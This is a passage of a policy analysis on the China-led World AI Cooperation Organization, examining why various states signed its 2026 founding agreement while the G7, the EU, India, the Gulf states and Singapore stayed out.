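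Esther Dweck, Brazil's minister for management and innovation in public services, represented the country at the ceremony, according to a photograph caption in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Her ministry runs much of Brazil's digital government, which suggests that Brazil is interested in using AI in public services as well as in diplomacy.

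*Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (Silva, 2026) called the decision a hedge between the United States and China. This is a journalist's interpretation, but it is plausible because China has been Brazil's largest trading partner since 2009, and President Trump put 50% tariffs on many Brazilian goods in 2025. But Vieira made his demand in Paris months before those tariffs, so Brazil wanted a larger role for developing countries even without a quarrel with Washington.

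### Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia gave one of the fullest explanations. Its economics minister, Airlangga Hartarto, signed on instructions that President Prabowo Subianto gave at a cabinet meeting on 13 July, three days before the ceremony. According to ANTARA, the Indonesian state news agency, Airlangga said that Indonesia "needs to be directly involved" in global AI governance and that fair benefits mattered most to developing countries trying to grow faster.

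Other Indonesian hopes were more commercial. Shangbao Indonesia's *中国成立世界人工智能合作组织 印尼等29个国家成为创始国* (2026), a report in a local Chinese-language newspaper, predicted that membership would open up investment in the digital economy. Starr reported that Angga Raka Prabowo, the deputy communications minister, described WAICO as part of "equitable technology transfer". But the articles that Magliveras describes do not oblige any member to transfer technology, so Indonesia would still have to negotiate any transfers separately.

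Airlangga also addressed the worry that Indonesia was taking sides. He said WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, because the two had different priorities. Indonesia has not joined Pax Silica, but it has worked with both China and the United States for years. Chinese state loans paid for most of its high-speed railway from Jakarta to Bandung, and in July 2025 it agreed on the outline of a trade deal with the United States.

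Malaysia has more at stake in the chip trade. It ranks fourth in the world in net exports of AI-related hardware, after Taiwan, South Korea and Thailand, according to International Monetary Fund figures that Starr cites. Much of this business depends on American technology and customers. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips, after US officials complained that such chips were reaching China through other countries.

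Malaysia's government was already cooperating with China on AI. During Xi's visit in April 2025, Malaysia exchanged two memoranda with China's planning agency, one on AI and one on the digital economy. Harapan Daily's *Two MoUs to develop digital economy, strengthen AI with China* reports that the second covers policy coordination and "regulatory alignment". Malaysia had therefore already agreed to discuss most of what WAICO's function of aligning members' rules required.

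But Malaysia has been careful about how far to go. In May 2025, a deputy minister announced that the country would build a national AI system on chips from Huawei, the Chinese technology company under US sanctions. The government retreated from the announcement within days. Joining an organization based in Shanghai is much less likely to offend Washington than placing a large order for Huawei chips.

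### Kazakhstan and Pakistan

Kazakhstan's President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev went to Shanghai himself. He praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading international institution shaping the future of AI, according to Xinhua. A guest would be expected to praise his host, but Kazakhstan had also shown its interest in AI at home by setting up a ministry for it in September 2025, and it sent the minister to sign.

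Kazakhstan's signature also fits what its diplomats call a multi-vector foreign policy of keeping good relations with several powers. The country depends on Russia for the main export route of its oil and on China for much of its trade, but its national supercomputer runs on chips from the American company Nvidia. It has signed up to both Pax Silica and WAICO, so it can ask both sides for investment.

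The evidence for Pakistan's motives is more circumstantial. Its foreign minister and deputy prime minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, signed. China is Pakistan's largest bilateral creditor, supplies most of its imported weapons, and has built power stations, roads and a port there since 2015. Given how close the two governments are, a refusal would have been more surprising.

Pakistan also has its own reasons to want help with AI. Its national AI policy of July 2025 set a target of training a million people by 2030. Even if Pakistan received all of China's 5,000 training places, they would cover half a percent of that target. Pakistan has also kept its links with the United States. It has been a "major non-NATO ally" since 2004, a status that eases military cooperation.

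### Serbia and Georgia

Serbia has been a candidate for EU membership since 2012, so it is supposed to bring its laws and foreign policy gradually into line with the EU's. It also hosted GPAI's meeting in Belgrade in December 2024. Serbia could join WAICO without giving up its EU candidacy or its work with GPAI, because the agreement contains no rules that would conflict with the EU's AI Act.

Serbia's ties to China are unusually strong for a European state. Chinese companies own its largest copper mine and its main steelworks, and a free-trade agreement with China took effect in July 2024. The government also refused to join the EU's sanctions on Russia after 2022, so signing alongside Russia fit its earlier policy.

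Georgia, which signed on 31 July, is also an EU candidate, but its government said in November 2024 that it would not seek to open accession talks before the end of 2028. Georgia formed a strategic partnership with China in 2023 and chose a Chinese-led consortium for a planned deep-sea port in 2024. The other seven EU candidates did not sign, which suggests that candidates with good relations with Brussels saw some risk in WAICO or too little benefit in joining.

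### South Africa, Ethiopia and Kenya

South Africa's government published a good deal that week about what it wanted from China. Science minister Blade Nzimande spent six days there with officials from the presidency, the treasury and the state's information technology agency. The South African Government's *Minister Blade Nzimande undertakes an official visit* (2026) says the visit was to end with the signing of the agreement. In Shanghai, Nzimande asked for support for science and technology parks in South Africa's special economic zones.

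Nzimande thanked China for the invitation to WAICO's launch and promised to help make the organization operational. His talks with China's science minister also covered joint laboratories, astronomy, quantum computing and cybersecurity, according to SAnews' *South Africa, China deepen AI and science partnership at global summit* (2026). He also thanked China for supporting South Africa's presidency of the G20, whose Johannesburg summit the United States had boycotted.

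After the conference, Nzimande visited Huawei. His department had signed a letter of intent with the company in 2025 covering cloud computing, AI, networks and training, according to the South African Government's *Minister Blade Nzimande strengthens cooperation with Huawei* (2026). Also in 2025, a delegation under the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, had asked the Export-Import Bank of China about finance for broadband, iAfrica reported. The delegation also agreed to take forward a memorandum on AI, according to The Citizen's *SA and China agree to collaborate on AI and innovation*. For South Africa, WAICO was one of many dealings with China, and probably not the most valuable.

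Ethiopia's innovation ministry said membership reflected the country's growing commitment to AI, digital transformation and technological cooperation, according to Xinhua. It named no project it hoped to get. But Ethiopia had a financial reason to stay on good terms with Beijing. It defaulted on a bond in December 2023, and China, its largest bilateral creditor, co-chaired the committee of governments that negotiated Ethiopia's debt relief.

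Kenya owes China for the railway from Mombasa to Nairobi, and in 2025 it converted some of those loans from dollars to yuan to reduce the interest. It is also close to the United States, which named it a major non-NATO ally in 2024. It had already joined the US-launched network of AI safety institutes, and signing in Shanghai did not require it to leave.

### Does signing repay or court China?

Nearly all of these governments had Chinese loans, factories or technology agreements before they signed. They may have signed in return for past help or in the hope of more, but this explanation holds only if governments with such ties were more likely to sign than those without them.

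The broadest measure of such ties is participation in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and trade agreements. China counts more than 150 countries as participants. Brazil never joined, but nearly all the other signatories did. About a fifth of the participants signed the WAICO agreement, compared with one of the roughly 45 countries outside the programme. The difference is large, but most of the countries outside are OECD members or recognise Taiwan, and would have been unlikely to sign anyway. More than 100 participants did not sign.

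Debt to China is a narrower test. The table lists some of the governments that have borrowed most from China, in total or relative to their size.

| Region | Signed by 31 July 2026 | Did not sign by then |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia | Angola, Djibouti, Egypt, Nigeria |
| Asia | Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan | Maldives, Sri Lanka |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Montenegro |
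| Latin America | Venezuela | Ecuador |

Angola fits the debt explanation least well. It has received about a quarter of all Chinese lending to Africa since 2000, by Boston University's count, but did not sign (unless it is the unnamed 38th founding member). Algeria does not fit either, since it has very little foreign debt of any kind and signed at the ceremony. The table is only a selection, so it is not enough to estimate debt's effect on the chance of signing, but it does show that heavy borrowing was neither necessary nor sufficient.

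Trade access to China also does not appear to be a reward for cooperation. South Africa and China signed a framework agreement earlier in 2026 that is to remove tariffs, and in July officials were aligning standards to support it, according to the South African Government's *Minister Parks Tau on signing of MOUs with standards regulators*. But China has offered tariff-free access to all 53 African states with which it has diplomatic relations, and only 13 of them signed the WAICO agreement.

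Existing contacts with China are also a more innocent reason why its partners were more likely to sign. Ministries that already dealt with Chinese officials would have heard about WAICO early, known whom to ask about it, and had staff who could prepare the papers. The list of signatories would look much the same whether China applied pressure or used these contacts. Evidence of a loan or debt waiver that depended on a signature would show that China applied pressure, but governments tend to keep such bargains private. The agreement, as Magliveras describes it, contains no such condition.

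The dependence argument is weaker still because governments give up little by signing. Signatories can stay in GPAI or Pax Silica, or remain candidates for EU membership, so even a mild wish to please China, or to hear what others are planning, could be enough. Some governments probably did sign as a favour to China, most likely Pakistan and Laos. For Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, a seat that requires little of them and good relations with both powers explain the decision at least as well as dependence does.

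### Criticism at home

Much of the reporting in signatory states came from state news services such as ANTARA, SAnews and Российская газета, which rarely question a treaty their own government has just signed. The clearest reservations came from Brazil, where Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, a sociologist at the Federal University of ABC near São Paulo, favours a closer alliance with China but argued that Brazil must have its own strategy. He said that Brazilian researchers, universities and the government lack their own computing infrastructure, so public money goes to foreign technology companies. His remarks appeared in *Adhesión de Brasil a entidad sobre IA impulsada por China* (2026), on a Chinese government-run site.

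He was speaking to Xinhua, which was unlikely to seek out anyone who opposed membership altogether. Even so, his point limits what Brazil can expect from WAICO, because swapping American cloud services for Chinese ones would leave the country just as dependent as before. The government had partly addressed this problem before it signed. Its 2024 AI plan set aside about 23 billion reais (some $4 billion at the time) over four years, including money for a supercomputer.

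South Africa's cabinet had a similar concern two weeks before the ceremony, though not about WAICO. According to the Ministry in the Presidency's *Statement on the Cabinet meeting of Wednesday, 1 July 2026* (2026), the cabinet released for public comment a report on research funding that warned against relying too much on foreign money and invoked the country's "scientific sovereignty". The same statement praised the deputy president's trip to China in June to seek investment. The cabinet evidently saw no contradiction between the two, and there need not be one if South Africa pays for its own share of joint projects.

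Ratification could lead to more open debate. Brazil's constitution requires Congress to approve treaties, and South Africa's parliament must approve most of them. Legislators in both countries will be able to ask what their country would pay and what it would get in return.

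## Why did no G7 or EU member sign?

None of the 31 countries that belong to the G7, the European Union or both signed in July, and none appears to have signed since. Their reasons varied. The United States is openly trying to keep other countries out of WAICO, while the European Commission, the EU's executive, said in October that it had received no formal invitation.

### Whom did China invite, and who came?

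China issued a general invitation to join. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said a month before the ceremony that all parties were welcome, as Zhao (2026) reported in *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*. The foreign ministry repeated the welcome on 26 October, according to People's Daily's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026).

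Several Western governments had also heard the plan from Chinese leaders in person, so they must have known about WAICO. Germany and South Korea took part in a roundtable in Shanghai in July 2025 where a Chinese vice foreign minister explained the proposal. The leaders of Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia attended the APEC meeting where Xi promoted it that November.

A general welcome is different from an invitation addressed to one government, like the one Singapore received. On 23 October 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU had received no formal invitation, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). The Brussels news site Rapporteur, citing unnamed sources, reported that China had proposed that the Commission join, and that the Commission had told experts from the member states about it that week. The Azerbaijani site Zerkalo.az relayed this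 report in *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* (2026). Both accounts could be true if Chinese diplomats raised the idea informally.

The reported proposal also has a legal problem because only states can be members. The EU itself could become an observer at most, and its 27 member states would have to join one by one.

It is less clear which Western governments sent officials to Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names no G7 or EU official at the ceremony, but it does not list everyone present. The Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) repeats the figure of 102 for the conference, but that figure counts countries and international organisations together.

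At least one European with an official role attended the conference. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the committee that drafts Europe's technical standards for AI, gave a keynote at a forum on standards (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). Some of the committee's standards are meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. But CEN and CENELEC, the standards bodies that run the committee, are not EU institutions, so his visit did not commit any government.

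### The United States

The American government has two objections that are easy to confuse. It dislikes international rules for AI, and it dislikes Chinese leadership in AI.

The United States has repeatedly opposed strict AI regulation and international control of AI. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation could kill the industry, according to The Standard's *Vance puts Europe China on notice over AI regulation*. That September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI. On 19 November, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management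 but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

The WAICO agreement does not regulate any company or AI system, so a dislike of AI rules is a poor explanation for staying out. A government with that objection should find WAICO easier to accept than the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the United States signed in 2024 under President Biden.

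Rivalry with China explains more. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published three days before China proposed WAICO, called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies and exporting American AI to allies. The United States also restricts sales of advanced chips to China. In June 2026 those limits still kept Chinese firms from buying advanced Nvidia processors, according to Quartz (2026). It would be odd for Washington to withhold chips from China while joining a Chinese-led organisation that promotes sharing AI technology.

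In January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, so his administration was also unlikely to join a new one, wherever it was based.

In August, the State Department drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, a US-backed text from June. They would lose their place in a US-led AI coalition if they also signed up for China's framework, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026), a Reuters report. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the letter read, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026). China's foreign ministry replied that it did not want camps in AI and that each country could choose its own partners.

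An American official argued that a country could not remain a credible partner in one group while belonging to its rival, according to *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026). Kazakhstan, which belongs to both groups, is the test case. The argument has some force where partners share sensitive chip technology, because a supplier has to trust its partners not to leak it, but much less for training courses or conferences.

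The warning may have had some effect. WAICO already had 38 signatories about a month after the ceremony, according to a South China Morning Post count cited in The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. China gave the same total on 9 November, so it appears that no state signed in between. American pressure could be the reason, but so could the end of the period in which states could sign as founders, or a lack of interest from other governments.

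Washington opposes a Chinese-led AI organisation that other countries join, but it does not object to discussing AI with Beijing. The Next Web reported that in July the two governments were preparing their first official AI talks under Trump.

### The European Union

The obstacle for EU members is more about who has the authority to sign than about the EU's AI Act, which does not conflict with the WAICO agreement. Under EU law, only the Union can conclude an international agreement that may affect its common rules, and one of WAICO's functions is to align members' AI rules and standards. A member state that wanted to sign would therefore have had good reason to consult the EU first. This might explain why none of the 27 governments signed, despite their differences, even though many of them separately joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also founded.

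The EU also had another AI treaty to support. It helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which the Commission signed for the whole EU in September 2024. The EU can still join a second organisation with different priorities, but it has less need to if it wants more countries to adopt the convention's rules.

Relations with China were also tense. Since 2019, EU policy has described China as a partner, a competitor and a systemic rival. Seventeen days before the ceremony, trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič met China's commerce minister in Brussels and complained that Chinese exports to the EU kept rising. He wanted results by October, according to The Standard's *EU trade chief wants results on trade talks with China by October* (2026). Joining China's new organisation during those talks would have given Beijing a diplomatic success and gained the EU nothing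 in return. This is an inference from the timing, as the Commission has not given trade as a reason for staying out.

Washington was pressing Europe at the same time. Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, told a Brussels audience in June that "we're in an AI war with China", as Dawn reported in *Envoy warns EU to side with US in 'AI war' with China*. On 25 June the Commission signed the declaration of Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, on the EU's behalf. According to Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026), the initiative coordinates export controls and joint investment in advanced chips.

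US pressure is too simple an explanation for the EU's absence from WAICO. Only twelve EU members were present for the AI Opportunity Statement, by EU Tech Loop's count (2026). *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) cites a Euronews report that France called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe". The article ran in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in highlighting that quote, but European doubts were real. In November, EU governments were still objecting that a US plan to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact was vague and could limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

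France best shows that a country can seek distance from Washington without joining WAICO. President Macron held a phone call with Xi before hosting the G7 summit in June, which Quartz called "unprecedented." But France wants Europe to depend less on foreign technology in general, and WAICO offers more of it.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has been willing to discuss AI with China for years. It invited China to its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, despite objections from some British politicians. In February 2025 it refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which China signed. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Both complaints would apply to the WAICO agreement, which excludes military AI and leaves most practical questions to a Council that does not exist yet. Britain also belongs to Pax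 Silica.

On 30 November 2026, four months after the ceremony in Shanghai, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain wants to negotiate when it chairs the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The proposal came too late to explain why Britain did not sign in July, but it shows what Britain wants from an AI agreement. The first three items concern control and safety, which are not among WAICO's work priorities.

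China and four other WAICO signatories are in the G20, so Burnham's proposed compact would not be limited to Western states, and Britain could pursue it without taking any position on WAICO. The United States is the harder problem, because the G20 works by consensus and Trump had rejected "robust regulation" eleven days earlier.

### Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia

Japan had the worst relations with China of the four. Relations deteriorated sharply in November 2025, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that an attack on Taiwan could lead Japan to use force. Japan also had its own advanced AI project to promote, the Hiroshima Process, which it started as G7 chair in 2023.

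Canada's relations with China were improving. Prime Minister Mark Carney went to Beijing in January 2026 and agreed to lower some tariffs on Chinese electric cars in return for better access for Canadian farm goods. Trump then threatened a 100% tariff on Canadian goods if Canada made a deal with China. About three-quarters of Canada's exports go to the United States, so another agreement with Beijing, even one with as few obligations as WAICO's, could have been expensive.

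South Korea and Australia are not in the G7, but both are close American allies and have joined Pax Silica. South Korea has more to lose from a split, because Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China and depend on American technology to do so. Australia banned the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025.

These circumstances make each country's absence unsurprising, but they are not the governments' own explanations. Japan, Canada, Australia and every EU state adopted the Paris declaration alongside China, according to Bird & Bird's *Paris AI Summit*, so they don't refuse on principle to put their names next to China's on an AI text.

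### What the West has offered instead

Western governments have put forward several initiatives of their own since early 2025.

| Initiative | Proposed or led by | Main subject | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris declaration, February 2025 | France | Sustainable and inclusive AI | Signed it |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | United States | Supply chains for chips, AI and minerals | Excluded |
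| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | United States | Regulation that favours innovation | Excluded |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | United Kingdom | Human control, disclosure and independent checks | Included, as a G20 member |

None of these is an organisation like WAICO, with members' dues and a voting council. Pax Silica is the closest to a rival in practice. It had 24 members by late June, according to Tao, but its declaration is not legally binding. In November, only nine partners joined the United States in signing a further Pax Silica declaration on protecting sensitive technology, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. That declaration set up five working groups but imposed no immediate trade restrictions.

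Most Western texts on AI also offer little to countries that want help getting started. Guey and colleagues scored eight Western-led instruments from 0 to 2 on how much they emphasise closing the global AI gap. Six, including the G7's Hiroshima Process and the EU's AI Act, scored 0, and none scored 2. The score is a little unfair to the AI Act, which is a product-safety law rather than a development programme, but neither it nor the Hiroshima Process offers the civil-service training that a country such as Zambia might want.

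### The case for staying out

The most practical worry is China's influence as host. The headquarters is in Shanghai, China ratified first, and the first few members will write the rules. China will probably also provide much of the early staff and money. Western governments would be endorsing an organisation they did little to shape.

Under the voting rules, Western states could block decisions if enough of them joined. Suppose that all 38 signatories ratify and always vote together. If 20 Western states joined, WAICO would have 58 members, and a decision would need 39 votes when everyone attended, so the original 38 could no longer pass anything alone. If all 31 G7 and EU members joined, a decision would need 46 of 69 votes, and they could block it with seven votes to spare. But the Council must first approve applicants, and China's partners might not admit enough Western states to block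 them. A blocking vote would also be of little use against the Secretariat's everyday choices, such as who teaches a course or which supplier gets an introduction.

Human rights are a second reason. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a London-based free-expression campaign group, makes this case in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak research institute CEIAS. He argues that China's idea of multilateralism rests on "cyber sovereignty", under which each state controls its own digital space largely free of human rights law. He expects WAICO to spread this idea by training officials, setting standards and building networks. Its members could then argue for it in more influential forums such as the UN.

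Caster's account of how influence spreads is convincing, since officials do tend to bring home what they learn on courses. But it can also support the opposite conclusion, because if WAICO's training will shape what officials in dozens of countries consider normal, Western governments have a reason to help decide what it teaches. Caster might answer that they would be outnumbered, which is true on the current list of signatories.

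He also objects that joining lends the organisation legitimacy. He calls Serbia's signature a "wake-up call" for Europe, because a European state has given early support to a body that he thinks exists to normalise Beijing's approach. Legitimacy matters to a new organisation, and a German or Japanese signature would have been worth more to China than most of those it got. But legitimacy does not come only from the West. The UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony, and many governments in Africa and Asia will care more about that than about who was missing.

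### The case for joining or observing

In 2025, a Nature editorial urged other countries to engage with China on AI governance. China and the United States together have nine-tenths of the world's AI computing capacity, according to a Stanford report that Quartz cited, so any arrangement that leaves China out will not cover many of the most capable models.

Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, gives a more specific reason in the same collection as Caster. She notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safety rules, than comparable Western ones. Many countries already use these models because they are cheap and free to adapt. If WAICO led to stricter testing, everyone would benefit, even in countries that never joined. Western governments have experience with such tests and could push for them as members.

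The best reply to Nature's call for engagement with China is that Western governments have better places to do it than the new organisation. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), an account by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reports that more than 170 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, a week before the signing in Shanghai. China and the United States both took part. They also hold their own talks, and engineers from both countries already meet in standards bodies. A Western government can discuss safety with China without paying dues to an organisation whose first plans are about training and supplier matching.

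There is also a commercial case. Christian Noyer, a former governor of the French central bank, argued that Chinese capital could help Europe build up its AI industry (Ye, *'We cannot rely entirely on America'*, 2026). Charles Michel, a former president of the European Council, has said that China and Europe both want to build technological capacity (China Daily, *Collaboration seen as key to shaping the future of AI*, 2026). Neither was a neutral observer, since Noyer was in Hong Kong to attract investors to Paris and Michel now teaches at a business school in Shanghai. But European companies can take Chinese investment or download Chinese models even if their governments don't join WAICO.

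Blablová thinks WAICO seems mostly to group together AI projects that China was already running with individual countries. If she is right, Western governments would not be endorsing much by joining, and they lose little by staying out. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through models and infrastructure than through WAICO's documents, and a Western boycott would not stop that.

### Does absence mean refusal?

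The United States drafted letters warning others not to join, so in practice it had decided against joining, whether or not it was ever invited.

The evidence suggests that nobody had formally raised the question of whether the EU should join. If Rapporteur's sources were right, the Commission briefed national experts on the proposal, which it probably would not have done had it already rejected it. But such briefings are routine and do not suggest that the EU was close to accepting. For the other absent governments, not signing in July is weak evidence of a firm refusal, because states can still apply later and lose little by waiting except the chance to help write the first rules.

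Observer status would suit some G7 and EU members better than membership. Observers can usually attend meetings and see documents without voting or paying dues, although WAICO's Council has not yet decided what its observers may do. The EU could observe without asking its 27 member governments to join, and Britain or Canada could learn what WAICO was planning without endorsing all of it. Having a few Western observers would also make it a little easier for China to defend the word "World" in the organisation's name.

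No state can become an observer until the agreement enters into force. Washington's reaction is also hard to predict. The draft letter was aimed at countries that sign up for China's framework. An observer could say that it had signed nothing, but the US administration, which tells its partners to "choose deliberately", might not accept that distinction.

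## Which large non-Western states stayed out?

Eleven of the most prominent countries outside the West are not among WAICO's known members: India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Nigeria, Turkey, Mexico, Argentina, Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines. Together they have about 2.3 billion people, more than twice as many as the G7 and the EU combined.

One of the 11 could in principle be the unidentified 38th founding member. Singapore is unlikely, because that member had apparently signed by mid-August and Singapore was still considering its invitation in September. India, the UAE, Argentina and the Philippines are also unlikely, because they belong to Pax Silica. Kazakhstan was still the only country in both groups on 12 September, according to Sun Media's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

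That leaves Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Nigeria, Turkey, Mexico and Thailand. China would probably have publicised a signature from any of them, so a smaller state is a better guess. None of the 11 appears to have signed since November either.

The table shows each state's status in three other groups. The GPAI column follows the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. BRICS partners may attend some meetings but are not full members.

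| Country | Pax Silica | GPAI | BRICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Joined February 2026 | Member | Member |
| UAE | Joined January 2026 | No | Member |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Joined February 2026 | Member by China's count |
| Egypt | No | No | Member |
| Nigeria | No | No | Partner |
| Turkey | No | Member | No |
| Mexico | No | Member | No |
| Argentina | Joined June 2026 | Member | Turned down an invitation in 2023 |
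| Singapore | Founding signatory, December 2025 | Member | No |
| Thailand | No | No | Partner |
| Philippines | Joined April 2026 | No | No |

Fudan University lists Saudi Arabia as a full BRICS member since January 2024, but the Saudi government has been vague about whether it finished joining.

Eight of the 11 belong to Pax Silica, GPAI or both, compared with four of the 37 known signatories. Part of that gap exists because rich or populous countries get more invitations than small, poor ones such as Lesotho.

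### India

India is the only member of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) that did not sign, but it does not seem to object to WAICO's aims. Shortly before the SCO's 2025 summit in Tianjin, unnamed Indian officials said they could endorse a text welcoming cooperation that included WAICO, without committing India to join. Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China’s Global AI Body* reported their remarks, citing the Economic Times.

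The SCO's leaders, including Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi, adopted a statement on AI on 1 September 2025. It covers "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards", according to the text in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. Under its agreement, WAICO is to align the same three things. India had therefore accepted much of WAICO's agenda ten months before the ceremony in Shanghai, through a group of which it was already a member.

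The Indian government does not appear to have explained since the signing why India stayed out. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an Indian opinion piece, suggests security concerns and geopolitical alignments as reasons. Both are plausible, but India also had its own project to protect.

After India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Randhir Jaiswal said that visiting leaders had asked for India's help in building their own AI capabilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *India AI Impact Summit a 'grand success', says MEA's Randhir Jaiswal* (2026). Although a host's account of its own summit is bound to be flattering, it shows that India wants to supply the kind of help that WAICO plans to organise. Joining would have made India one member among many in China's effort to do the same.

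The summit's New Delhi Declaration also attracted more countries than WAICO has. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) counted 86, including China, the United States and the UAE. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs includes the WAICO signatories Ethiopia, Senegal and Serbia. The two totals measure different things, though, because the declaration refers to voluntary and non-binding principles, and a government could endorse it without paying dues or asking a parliament for approval.

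India's relations with China are a further obstacle. A border clash in 2020 killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese, and India then banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps. Relations had improved by late 2025, when direct flights resumed, but an Indian government would still find it awkward to send officials to Shanghai for AI training or to let a body based there introduce suppliers. Pakistan is also a founding member, which probably made joining less attractive to India.

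India also moved closer to the United States on AI during the summit. It joined Pax Silica, which had left it out at the launch two months earlier, and the two governments issued a joint declaration on AI, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to ‘maximise’ signatories*. But India does not simply follow Washington. It kept buying Russian oil in 2025 despite American pressure, and President Trump responded with 50% tariffs on many Indian goods. India's rivalry with China and its ambition to lead developing countries would have kept it out of WAICO even without Pax Silica.

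The Week warns that India risks isolation, particularly as it hosts this year's BRICS summit. That seems exaggerated for now, since WAICO has no Council or programmes to exclude it from. The risk will grow if the first members agree on technical standards that Indian companies have to meet in African or Southeast Asian markets.

### The Gulf states

The Gulf monarchies did not act together. Oman signed at the ceremony, the UAE and Qatar had joined Pax Silica six months earlier, and Saudi Arabia had chosen GPAI. GPAI (2026) welcomed Saudi Arabia at the New Delhi summit and called for expansion "on the basis of shared values", a condition that evidently does not exclude an absolute monarchy.

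The UAE's most obvious reason to be careful is its need for American chips. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE and the US announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the first part for OpenAI. The project needs advanced Nvidia chips, which require US export licences. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company.

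Washington eased its chip restrictions on the UAE again around the time of the WAICO ceremony, after Emirati support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline that accompanied MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The UAE would have risked this valuable concession by signing in Shanghai that month, in return for training and introductions it hardly needs.

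This kind of choice has a precedent. G42 removed Huawei equipment from its systems and sold its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. A year later, G42 and an Emirati university still built their K2 Think model on an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but downloading a model is much less visible to American officials than signing a treaty.

Saudi Arabia's absence is harder to explain. Its AI company Humain also depends on American chips, but the kingdom has not joined Pax Silica, and it has founded an international organisation of its own. The Digital Cooperation Organization, based in Riyadh since 2020, includes Nigeria, Kuwait and Bahrain, as well as Oman and Pakistan, whose membership did not stop them from signing up to WAICO. At an earlier Saudi summit, its members adopted a joint text on using AI to benefit people and nations, according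 to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration*. Like India, Saudi Arabia would gain less than most states from joining an organisation led by another country.

This is evidence of what the UAE and Saudi Arabia stood to lose or gain, not their own explanation for not signing.

### Singapore

Singapore has explained its position better than any other country that stayed out. It would also be one of the most useful members WAICO could recruit, because it ranks third in the Global AI Index that Starr cites, behind the United States and China.

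Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, told parliament in September that the country's participation in an initiative depends on its objectives, on common interests and on how it complements Singapore's existing work. According to MDDI, that work includes a Cyber Dialogue with the United States, a Digital Policy Dialogue with China and a commission of the UN's telecommunication agency with members from both countries. Singapore also started a digital programme in the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 UN members, through which governments share experience to build capacity. The ministry called one-to-one comparisons between initiatives "less meaningful" and declined to rank WAICO against Pax Silica.

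Singapore had signed the Pax Silica declaration at its launch (Ng, 2025, *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*). The declaration covers data centres and fibre-optic cables as well as AI. Singapore also works with Chinese technology. In late 2025, its national AI programme released a version of Sea-Lion, a language model for Southeast Asia, built on Alibaba's Qwen instead of an American model.

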